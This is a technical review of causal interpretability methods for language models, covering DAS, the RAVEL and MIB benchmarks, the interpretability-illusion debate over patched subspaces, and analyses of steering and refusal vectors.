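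A short calculation shows how DAS can produce this pattern. Suppose the later layers respond linearly, so that moving the activation by a vector e changes the log-odds by g·e. Let d = s − h be the difference between the source and base activations. Replacing the whole activation changes the log-odds by d·g, while a swap along a unit vector v changes them by

(v·d)(v·g)

If v points along d, as a mean difference roughly does, this also equals d·g. But another direction can do better. The largest possible value is

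(‖d‖‖g‖ + d·g) / 2

and the v that achieves it lies halfway between d and g. For example, if d and g both have length one and their cosine is 0.2, replacing the whole activation has an effect of 0.2, whereas swapping along the best single direction has an effect of 0.6. The partial swap is three times as strong as the full one because it turns the difference between the inputs into movement along a direction to which the output is more sensitive.

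In the control task, the relevant words are "dog" and "give", so g is different and its cosine with d should be about zero. The mean difference then has no effect, but the best direction still has an effect of 0.5. Selectivity is 0.2 for the mean difference and only 0.1 for the best direction. The 6.9-billion-parameter model shows this pattern, since DAS has more than three times the effect of the mean difference but lower selectivity.

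DAS can find such directions because its loss keeps falling as the predicted word becomes more probable, even after the effect exceeds that of a full swap. The next section covers researchers' disagreement about whether these subspaces are misleading.

The control task does not show how much of the real effect is of this kind, because it measures what DAS can do with arbitrary words. DAS may rely less on that ability when the network already connects the inputs to the outputs. Selectivity is also an easy test for the other methods. Probe training, for example, does not use the next word, so changing that word leaves the probe's direction the same.

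As another control, Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to randomly initialised networks that performed at chance on the task of comparing pairs. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because there were many more random connections to search through. Arora and colleagues likewise found that DAS had an effect in Pythia-1b before any training. In the trained model, DAS and probe interventions mostly had their largest effects at the same token positions in each layer. This agreement is better evidence about the network than the size of DAS's effects.

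### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a swap changes only one attribute of an entity, since a large effect on one answer doesn't show whether the swap has side effects. For example, swapping the "continent" subspace from Tokyo into Paris in Llama2-7B should make the model continue "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but it should still continue "People in Paris speak" with "French". The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and the Iso score is the share that leave other attributes unchanged. The table gives the average of the two scores, in percent, for the best layer.

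| What the swap replaces | What the choice of subspace was based on | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | a classifier for the attribute | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE latents | a classifier for the attribute | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace from an adversarial probe | attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons | effect on the target | 52.2 | 49.8 |
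| DAS subspace | effect on the target | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Selected neurons, multi-task | effects on the target and other attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS subspace, multi-task | effects on the target and other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Because this score is an ordinary average and not a harmonic mean, an edit that does nothing would score at least 50. The principal components and the SAE latents therefore did worse than no edit. The SAE was also at a disadvantage because each swap replaced the activation with an imperfect reconstruction. Ordinary DAS beat the do-nothing score by only about seven points.

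The main weakness of ordinary DAS was its side effects. For example, swapping the continent subspace also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task DAS, which adds a penalty for such changes to the training loss, scored 4 to 8 points higher. So DAS again did best when its training most closely matched the test. But the test used entities (such as cities) or prompts that were not in the training data, so the improvement was not just memorisation.

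None of the five supervised methods could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. Since these methods had different training objectives, their shared failure more likely reflects how the model stores the attributes than a flaw in any one method.

### DAS against SAE latents with the same supervision

In RAVEL, the SAE latents were at a disadvantage because a classifier chose them without any test of their effects. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) removes much of this disadvantage by training a mask to select which SAE latents, principal components or neurons to swap so as to maximise agreement with the algorithm. DAS had the same objective but could also learn the directions themselves.

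The table gives the IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. In the multiple-choice questions, the algorithm first finds the position of the right answer in the list and then looks up its letter.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of answer, Gemma-2-2B | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
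| Letter of answer, Gemma-2-2B | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| Continent of city, Gemma-2-2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Language of city, Llama-3.1-8B | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Carried one, Llama-3.1-8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Carried one, Gemma-2-2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

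DAS usually scored highest, and the SAE latents were generally no better than plain neurons. The mask chose latents by their effects, so poor labels cannot explain the SAE result, though they might in AxBench. Mueller and colleagues find DAS's lead unsurprising because only DAS learns its features with supervision from the algorithm. They treat its score as a ceiling against which to judge unsupervised methods.

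DAS and the neuron method were trained on the same measure, so DAS's lead of 5 to 13 points in the first five rows comes from its freedom to use directions that combine neurons. The network's variables may lie along such directions, or a more flexible search may only find stronger edits. In the last row, every method, including DAS, was at chance at finding a carried one in Gemma, which suggests that DAS can't always produce the result it is trained for. Gemma reads each digit as a separate token and may not compute a carried one in this way.

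Swapping the whole activation scored 100% on the letter of the answer at its best layer, higher than DAS. At a layer where the activation's only relevant content is the final answer, replacing the whole activation works perfectly but gives no evidence of a separate variable. The position of the answer is a harder test because the swap has to change the position without carrying over the source's letter.

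MIB has received few new entries for this kind of test. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one team submitted two methods. These made significant gains by projecting activations onto a few dimensions or transforming them nonlinearly. Nonlinear methods can find variables that DAS misses, but they can also more easily fit a wrong hypothesis.

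Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead learned features without using outputs or labels. They divided the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B into up to 32,000 regions, each with its own centre and a ten-dimensional subspace for variation within it. On localisation benchmarks, these features did better than large SAEs, beat masked neurons on five of eight tasks and were often competitive with DAS. Choosing which features to swap still takes supervision. But the features were learned from activations alone, so their success suggests that some of the structure DAS uses is already present in the activations, and that SAEs do badly partly because single directions are the wrong kind of unit.

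### What a partial score can hide

Most scores in these benchmarks are well below 100%, and a partial score is hard to interpret. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers and used DAS to test several algorithms at each layer. Up to layer 4, the model held the three numbers separately. At layer 11, it held only the total. Between those layers, every algorithm that first adds two of the numbers was partly right, and the one that adds the first and second scored highest.

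The hypothesis that a layer holds the total scored 100% everywhere, even in the early layers where the model had not yet added anything. As with the pairs of words in BERT, this is because a subspace that contains all three numbers also determines their sum.

An alignment can also get a respectable score by tracking the wrong variable. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small on the formula "(A and B) or C", where each part is true half the time. DAS found a subspace for the formula's result with an IIA of about 78%. The researchers then sorted the inputs into groups within which swaps nearly always worked. In one group "A and B" was false, so the result simply equalled C. The subspace held C, not the result. If A, B and C are independent, a subspace that holds only C should in fact score 81%:

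- When C is true in the source, the swap always gives the right answer. This happens half the time.
- When C is false in the source, the swap is right only if "A and B" has the same value in both inputs, which has a probability of 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625.

The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.81, close to the DAS result. By repeating the procedure, the researchers found the separate variables and the order in which the model combines them.

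They also applied it to multi-task DAS, the most successful method in RAVEL. In Llama-3.1-8B, a subspace trained to isolate a city's language had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data, but about 98% for swaps among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking cities. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few large languages and does not represent language in general. The high scores may not support even that conclusion, because a swap between two English-speaking cities should not change the answer, so an edit that did nothing would also pass. Only swaps between cities with different languages can show that the subspace carries the language, and those mostly failed.

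## Patched subspaces that work through an unused pathway

DAS can find a direction that passes the patching test even in a part of the network that contributes almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. In the three-unit network, for example, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output to 5, as patching the third hidden value does. But the third hidden value, which normally carries x to the output, stays at 1. Several of the researchers who developed DAS deny that this is an illusion.

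### How two useless directions make a useful one

A patch along v works only if v·h differs between the two inputs and moving the activation h along v changes the output. These two properties can come from different directions. Let n and q be perpendicular unit vectors. The activations on the two inputs differ along n, but n does not affect later computation. The direction q is dormant, which means that moving along it would change the output, but the activations have the same component along it on both inputs.

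Let W be the matrix that reads the activation, so that Wn = 0, and let

v = (n + q)/√2

With h for the base activation and s for the source, q·s equals q·h, so the difference along v comes entirely from n:

v·s − v·h = (n·s − n·h)/√2

The patch adds this multiple of v to h. Since W ignores n, the result is

Wh′ = Wh + ½(n·s − n·h) Wq

Patching along n alone or q alone would have no effect, because W maps n to zero and the two activations have the same component along q. Patching along their sum moves the activation along q because the two activations differ along n. If the two directions have weights cos α and sin α, the movement along q is proportional to cos α sin α, which is largest when the weights are equal.

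The hidden layer of an MLP is a likely place for such pairs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP expands a 768-entry vector to 3,072 hidden values, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a matrix that reduces it to 768 entries. That matrix maps a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions to zero.

### A direction in an MLP that the task hardly uses

Makelov and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification, a task where earlier research had traced much of the computation. GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with the name that has appeared only once, "Mary". At the last token, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal that shows whether the repeated name was introduced first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read this signal and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two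 groups of heads, and the earlier research found that it contributed little.

The researchers used DAS to find one direction for name order in this MLP's hidden values and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The names, objects, places and template in the test sentences were not in the training data. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each patch removed, and how often the model then predicted the wrong name, as it should after a successful patch. When a patch removes 100% of the difference, the two names are equally likely on average.

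| What the patch replaces | Logit difference removed | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden values of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing all the hidden values slightly strengthened the right answer, but replacing them along just one direction removed nearly half of the logit difference. In their null-space test, the researchers removed the part of that direction that the output matrix ignores. Most of the effect disappeared, even though the ignored part has no effect by itself. This part had a length of about 0.65 and the rest about 0.75, close to the equal lengths that the algebra predicts. If the output responds linearly, these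 figures imply that about five sixths of the patch's effect came from differences along the ignored part.

The patch's effect seems to depend on where the MLP is in the network rather than on anything it has learned about names. The researchers ran DAS on a copy of the MLP with random weights, scaled to give outputs of the same length, and added the change caused by the patch to the real MLP's output. This removed even more of the logit difference than patching the direction in the trained MLP.

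The problem persisted in a larger subspace. With 100 dimensions, the MLP patch removed 62% of the logit difference and produced the wrong name 13% of the time. When the researchers split each basis vector into its ignored part and the rest, then patched the space spanned by all 200 parts, these figures fell to 17% and 2%. Each part now took its own value from the source, so a difference along an ignored direction could no longer cause movement along a dormant one. In the residual stream, the same procedure barely changed the effect of patching.

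Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual stream. An MLP's output matrix can usually write any vector to the residual stream, so some hidden direction could write the signal, whether or not the MLP does. The signal can also usually still be read from the MLP's hidden values. When the researchers shifted the residual stream forwards or backwards along a random direction by a thousandth of its length, a classifier on the hidden values identified the sign of the shift with 83% accuracy.

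### The direction they accept

The researchers consider the DAS direction in the residual stream faithful to the model's computation, and they ran several checks beyond the patch itself. They could not apply the null-space test directly, because every direction in the residual stream after layer 8 is read by at least one later component. They therefore counted a direction as unused if the three main name-copying heads do not read it when computing where to attend. For that computation, the heads read 192 of the 768 dimensions. The part of the DAS direction within these dimensions had a length of 0.91, compared with about 0.5 for a random direction, and patching along that part alone kept most of the effect.

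They also used the gradient of the attention scores, without patching, to compute the direction that most strongly shifts these heads' attention from one name to the other. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the DAS direction, and patching along it removed 111.5% of the logit difference. Activations projected onto either direction clearly separated the two name orders.

Finally, they checked which components write to the DAS direction on ordinary sentences. Only the heads already known to carry the name-order signal wrote different amounts for the two orders. The layer-8 MLP did not, although it wrote strongly to that direction when they patched its own DAS direction. Everything that earlier layers contribute at the last token passes through the residual stream, so no signal from an earlier component can bypass a patch there. The researchers therefore recommend running DAS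 in the residual stream and testing the result with more than its effect on the output.

### Editing a fact where it may not be stored

In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to change the facts that the larger GPT-2 XL recalls, for example to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained a separate direction in an MLP for each of 40 pairs of facts. Patching along these directions often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of each direction or patched the whole MLP instead.

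"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" connects this to ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing an MLP's output matrix from W to W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For hidden values h, this change adds (b·h)a to the MLP's output. Subtracting (v·h)v from the hidden values adds −(v·h)Wv. The two edits match if Wv = ca for some number c and b·h = −c(v·h). Adding a vector that W maps to zero to v can change v·h without changing Wv, which leaves much freedom to make the edits match.

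In layers 20 to 35, the researchers found edits of this kind that closely approximated ROME's. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, with 1 meaning certainty. Without the ignored part, every score was below 0.001. ROME can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, which would explain an earlier finding that it succeeds even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. This is no problem for someone who only wants to change the fact, but a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stores it.

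### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the null-space test also rejects good explanations. They apply it to the third hidden value of the three-unit network, which everyone in the dispute regards as a correct place to find x. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so this direction splits into an ignored part and the rest:

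(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

They then patch from x = 5 into x = 1 with only the second part. The activations differ by (4, 0, 4), whose dot product with (0, 0.4, 0.2) is 0.8. The patch adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16), which raises the output by 0.8, to 1.8 instead of 5. The correct direction would therefore count as illusory under the test.

However, this figure depends on leaving the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length one. When the vector is rescaled to that length, the output is 5, so the third hidden value passes. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but rescaling removes the illusion.

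The test cannot identify the illusory direction in this network, with or without rescaling. The network has only one output, so the part of any direction that affects it must point along (0, 2, 1). With rescaling, every direction that affects the output therefore passes, including (1, 1, 0)/√2. Without rescaling, (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives 2.6 and so keeps 40% of its effect, while the correct direction keeps 20%. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where an MLP writes 768 numbers and the effective part of a direction can point in many ways.

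One can take the objection further, because the third hidden value is itself the sum of an ignored vector and a dormant one:

(0, 0, 1) = ⅓(1, −1, 2) + ⅓(−1, 1, 1)

The output weights map the first vector to zero, and activations never vary along the second. The "correct" direction therefore has the same structure that is supposed to make the other direction illusory. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this symmetry and show that rotating the hidden layer makes (1, 1, 0)/√2 take the role of the third hidden value.

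Wu and colleagues argue that a faithful direction will normally have a part that doesn't affect later layers. Inputs move a layer's activations only within a limited region, and there is no reason for that region to be perpendicular to every direction that has no effect on later layers. They agree that directions like the one in the layer-8 MLP are common, but regard this as a fact about how networks represent information.

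### How strong the evidence from GPT-2 is

Wu and colleagues also argue that DAS never really succeeded in the MLP. Its direction there had an IIA of 4.2%, compared with about 85% in their earlier study of the Alpaca model. They would read 4.2% as a failure to find any structure, so they argue that nobody who relied on IIA would have been misled. When they repeated the experiment, they got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP's hidden values.

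They argue that the share of the logit difference removed overstates the patch's effect. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference but barely changes the probability. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but GPT-2 does not start so close to even. It typically gives the right name odds of about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of the logit difference would reduce those odds to roughly 6 to 1.

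A low IIA is also weak evidence that a component does not matter. Makelov and colleagues point out that four heads write the name-order signal and three main heads read it, so changing one component may not be enough to flip the answer. The reply supports this point. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on single heads in layer 8, every head had an IIA of 0%, including the two known to carry the signal. Judged by IIA alone, those two heads would look even less relevant than the MLP.

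The objection to the fact experiment is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, so the result is weak evidence of what DAS would find with a varied training set and new test facts. The objection does not affect the algebra or the comparison with ROME, and the experiment on names did use new test sentences.

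### Whether creating a variable counts as finding one

Both sides agree on what the patches do, but they describe the unpatched network differently. The first hidden value of the three-unit network can be split into two equal parts:

(x, 0, 0) = ½(x, x, 0) + ½(x, −x, 0)

The first part contributes x to the output, the second contributes −x, and the third hidden value contributes another x, so the output is x − x + x. A patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes only the first term, which makes the output x′ − x + x = x′. On this description, the patch changes one of several existing copies of x. If the network instead computes x through the third hidden value alone, the patch creates a new copy.

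Wu and colleagues think that a network can have several correct descriptions and that a good method should be able to find all of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that a network could contain copies of a signal that cancel out, and that they have no definition of a true explanation that would exclude such copies. But they think cancellation is the less likely account of GPT-2, because strong signals should rarely cancel almost exactly, and the same apparent copies appear when the MLP's weights are random. The account would also apply to nearly every MLP between two communicating components, although most of these MLPs seem to play little part in any given task.

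Their position depends on treating attention heads and MLPs as the proper units of explanation. In the three-unit network, a rotation turns the illusory direction into the correct one. In GPT-2, that rotation would have to mix an MLP's hidden values with the residual stream. They argue that such a mixture would explain the model less well, since heads and MLPs tend to do different kinds of work. Describing the model in terms of heads and MLPs seems reasonable to me, but no patching result can show that it is the right choice.

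### When the alignment can take any form

If creating a variable always counts as finding one, almost any algorithm can be found in almost any network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a version of this. DAS rotates the activation, swaps some coordinates and rotates back. They allow any invertible function in place of the rotation, and show that a perfect alignment then exists under five conditions:

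- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because each input produces a different activation. A complicated enough function can therefore compute the algorithm's answer from the swapped coordinates, then choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. The network only has to be capable of producing the output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a function from limited data.

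Their experiments show that training can nevertheless come close. With reversible neural networks as the alignment functions, IIA on the task of comparing two pairs of objects exceeded 80% in a small network with random weights. In the trained network, rotations worked much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, but the reversible networks worked almost perfectly at every layer. A flexible enough alignment therefore gave no evidence about where the network holds a variable. IIA for one algorithm, which copies the first object, stayed near 50% with every kind of alignment, probably because the functions were still too small.

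They also tested name order in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Flexible alignment functions reached an IIA of 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer alignment function fitted it almost perfectly throughout training. The IIA of linear alignments followed the model's accuracy much more closely, although it was sometimes higher.

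The flexible alignments failed on test sentences with names absent from the training data, so testing on new material is a useful safeguard. However, it would not have excluded the direction in GPT-2's MLP, which kept its effect on new names and a new template. Restricting the alignment to rotations is not enough either, since ordinary DAS, which has that restriction, found this direction. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more believable but say they cannot justify this intuition formally.

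### Activations that no input produces

Another test of a patch is whether it leaves the network in a state that could occur naturally. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patches often fail this test. Suppose that the activations for one class fill a circle of radius r around their mean, which is at the origin. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from the mean. The paper also reports that, in real models, patches along mean differences, SAE reconstructions and a version of DAS all produced activations whose distribution differed from the natural one.

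They call such a divergence harmless when later computation ignores it, and pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway (a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs) or changes behaviour in contexts the experiment did not test. The label depends on the claim the patch is meant to support, so the same divergence can be both harmless and pernicious.

In the three-unit network, the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the hidden values at (3, 2, 1) instead of the natural (5, 0, 5). The output weights map the difference, (−2, 2, −4), to zero, so the divergence does not undermine a claim about the output as a whole. But the patch also activates the second hidden value, which is always zero on natural inputs, so it would mislead anyone trying to find out which hidden value carries x.

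As a remedy, Grant and colleagues train the alignment to keep patched activations close to natural ones. For each patch, they average the natural activations of inputs that have the variable values the patch is meant to produce. With t for this target and h′ for the patched activation, the extra loss is

½‖h′ − t‖² − ½ cos(h′, t)

In the three-unit example, t is (5, 0, 5). The squared distance is 24 for the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2, 16 for the patch along the third hidden value and 0 for the patch along (1, 0, 1)/√2. The loss would therefore favour (1, 0, 1)/√2, the direction in which natural activations vary.

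In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this loss a small weight reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In a small artificial task, the researchers trained one alignment with the usual DAS loss and another with only a version of the new loss. Divergence was 0.032 with the DAS loss and 0.007 with the new one, and IIA was above 99% with both. The alignment trained with the new loss also worked better on groups of classes that were absent from its training data. The researchers stress that reducing divergence does not guarantee that a patch avoids hidden pathways, and they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

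### Checking a direction against other methods

A simpler check is to replace the DAS direction with a mean difference. The mean difference comes from activations on natural inputs, so it has almost no component along a dormant direction. If the DAS direction works only because it mixes an ignored direction with a dormant one, this replacement should remove the effect.

On average, patching along the mean difference moves the activation by the same amount as patching the whole component. If later layers respond roughly linearly, the GPT-2 results therefore imply that patching along the mean difference in the layer-8 MLP should increase the logit difference by about 8%, whereas patching along the DAS direction reduces it by 46.7%. In the residual stream, patching along the mean difference should reduce it by about 124%, compared with 140.7% for the DAS direction. The check would then reject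 the MLP direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider illusory, and keep the residual-stream direction, which they accept. They did not report this comparison for the MLP.

The check fails when the same layer also contains a pathway that the network uses. In the three-unit network, patching along the mean difference, (1, 0, 1)/√2, gives the same output as patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, although the mean-difference patch works through the third hidden value and the other works through the second. Comparing the internal states would reveal this difference.

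A probe is a less reliable control than a mean difference, because it gives extra weight to directions in which activations vary little, and dormant directions are of this kind. Suppose that a concept y is 1 or −1 and that a layer has two hidden values:

h₁ = y + noise with variance 1
h₂ = 0.01y + noise with variance 0.01

Later layers depend on h₂ but not on h₁. The mean difference between the classes is (2, 0.02), and dividing each entry by its variance gives a probe direction of (2, 2), which weights h₁ and the nearly dormant h₂ equally. Patching along the probe direction from a positive example into a negative one raises h₂ by 1.01 on average, about 50 times the natural difference between the classes. Patching along the mean difference raises h₂ by only 0.02. A probe and DAS could agree here because both act through the same otherwise unused pathway.

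Mean differences can activate hidden pathways too, particularly when a class contains several kinds of example. Grant and colleagues construct a network in which class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The mean difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One hidden unit in the next layer computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

which is zero for all four natural activations. Adding the mean difference to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit's value becomes 0.5. The network now answers "A", but only because of a unit that is silent on every natural example of A. With the other class B activation, the same edit works through a unit that class A does use. A DAS direction that relied on the silent unit could therefore agree with the mean difference on some inputs.

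The check can also reject a good direction. A mean difference may contain incidental differences between the two sets of examples, or come from a token position where the concept has a different form. Its patch can then fail for reasons unrelated to dormant pathways. A partial loss of effect is especially hard to interpret, because DAS tends to find directions with a larger effect than a full swap even where the network does use the concept. The clearest warning sign is that patching one direction has a large effect while replacing the whole component has almost none, as in the layer-8 MLP.

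## Different directions that produce the same behaviour

Two steering vectors can point in nearly opposite directions and still change a behaviour by the same amount, if the behaviour does not depend on the components in which they differ. Suppose a behaviour score equals the first entry of an activation. Adding (1, 3) or (1, −3) raises the score by 1, although the cosine between these vectors is −0.8. Vectors that point in nearly the same direction can also have opposite effects. The cosine between (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1) is 0.98, but adding the first raises the score and adding the second lowers it.

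### What a small edit does to the output

Let F(h) be the list of logits that the network computes from an activation h. For a small strength a,

F(h + a v) ≈ F(h) + a J v

where J is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each word in the vocabulary. Each row is the gradient of one word's logit. If Jn = 0 for some vector n, then J(v + n) = Jv, so v and v + n have the same first-order effect on every logit. The vectors with this property make up the null space of J.

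It is much easier for two directions u and v to have the same effect on a single score. If g is the gradient of the score, they only need to satisfy g·u = g·v. In an activation with 4,096 entries, the vectors u that satisfy this for a given v form a 4,095-dimensional set. This holds in any network, whether or not J has a null space.

J may not have an exact null space in a language model. The vocabulary usually has many more words than an activation has entries, so J can map every direction to a nonzero output. A vector added to the residual stream also reaches the output matrix directly unless later layers subtract it. Directions with a very small effect are more likely than directions with none.

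Different vectors can also have similar effects because later components turn them into similar signals. For example, an attention head projects the activation onto far fewer dimensions than the residual stream has, so it gives the same output for vectors that differ only outside those dimensions.

### Three refusal vectors and one set of connections

Cheng and colleagues looked for such shared components using three kinds of refusal vector in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. One was a mean difference. They trained the other two by gradient descent, one to make example responses more probable and the other to make a response more probable relative to a contrasting one. In each model, they applied all three vectors at the same layer.

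The researchers treated the later layers as a graph of connections between attention heads, MLPs and the output. They scored each connection by multiplying the change that steering caused in the sending component's output by the gradient of a logit difference at the receiving component. The logit difference was between the token the steered model preferred and the token the unsteered model preferred. They averaged the gradient over ten steering strengths, up to the full edit, because a gradient at one point describes only the effect of a small edit.

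They then kept a set C of high-scoring connections and reset all others to their unsteered values. With m for the logit difference, the share of the steering effect that survives is

(m(C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

For the mean-difference vector, about a tenth of the connections (900 of 8,790 in Gemma and 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama) preserved 85% of the effect. The three vectors' sets of connections largely overlapped and could replace one another.

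The cosines between the vectors were low, at 0.10 to 0.42, but well above what chance would produce. Two random vectors in Llama's 3,072-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. If two unit vectors share a component and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine is the square of that component's length. The measured cosines therefore correspond to shared components of length 0.32 to 0.65, which could produce much of the effect.

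Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers set the less important entries of each vector to zero, and most of the steering effect remained until they had zeroed about 85% of the entries in Gemma and 96% in Llama. The remaining entries overlapped between the three vectors more than expected by chance. Much of each vector was apparently unnecessary for steering, and differences between the unnecessary entries can keep the cosine similarity low.

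The researchers also found that steering works mostly without changing attention patterns. When they froze every pattern at its unsteered value, the success rate of steering with the mean difference changed by 8.8% on average across three models. Freezing the value vectors, which carry the information a head moves between positions, changed it by 64%. When its pattern is fixed, a head multiplies the steering vector by a fixed matrix, apart from a rescaling by the normalisation step, and adds the result to the residual stream.

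One head in layer 16 of Gemma turned all three vectors into outputs associated with words like "forbidden", even though applying the logit lens directly to one of the trained vectors had revealed no such meaning. A head in layer 25 produced words related to harm from two of the vectors but not the third, so the mechanisms overlap but are not identical.

Cheng and colleagues compared these sets with random connections, which are a weak baseline because most of them carry little of any edit's effect. A better control would be a vector for another concept at the same layer. If its effect passed through the same connections, the overlap would be evidence of how edits spread from that layer more than of anything specific to refusal. The study covered only refusal. Some of the training text for the two learned vectors was also generated by steering with the mean difference, so the three methods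 were not independent.

### Whether behaviour can identify a vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath use the null space of J to argue that steering vectors are "fundamentally non-identifiable". If n is in the null space, adding βn to a steering vector v doesn't change its first-order effect, whatever the number β. An observer therefore can't tell from the outputs which of these vectors someone used. The proof is correct for small edits if J has a null space.

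But they define equivalence as equal outputs on every prompt, and J changes from one prompt to the next, so a vector meets their definition only if it is in J's null space for every prompt. They assume that prompts share a null space, which matters because they might not. If Llama-3.1-8B's output depended on only 57 of 4,096 dimensions for any one prompt, and those dimensions varied freely between prompts, 72 prompts would be enough to cover the whole space and leave no shared null space.

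The figure of 57 comes from their own measurements, which did not use J. They recorded activations on 200 prompts, computed the covariance matrix and counted its singular values above 0.01. The counts were 57 to 63 for Llama and 116 to 139 for Qwen2.5-3B, depending on the layer, and they treated all remaining dimensions as the null space. However, the covariance of 200 activations can have at most 199 nonzero singular values. This method would assign at least 95% of Llama's space and 90% of Qwen's to the null space even if the network used every direction. (The null-space shares in the paper, about 94% for Llama and 86% to 88% for Qwen, do not match its stated formula, which gives about 98.5% and 93% to 94%.)

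This method counts dormant directions, such as the second hidden value of the three-unit network, as part of the null space, and using more prompts would not fix that problem. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether their estimated null space matches the null space of J.

Their logit measurements suggest that it does not. They steered with a mean-difference vector v, then added a random perpendicular vector of the same length. The table shows how far each step moved the logits.

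| Trait | Qwen: adding v | Qwen: then adding the perpendicular vector | Llama: adding v | Llama: then adding the perpendicular vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

The supposedly inert vector moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as steering did in Qwen and 54% to 84% as far in Llama, although a vector mostly in the null space should hardly move them.

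The researchers took the same data as support for their claim, because adding the perpendicular vector moved the logits less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. The ratio of the first distance to the second was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding the perpendicular vector. A network equally sensitive in every direction would therefore give a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is within Qwen's range. Llama's lower ratios show that its logits are more sensitive to v than to a random vector, but not that the random vector has no effect on them.

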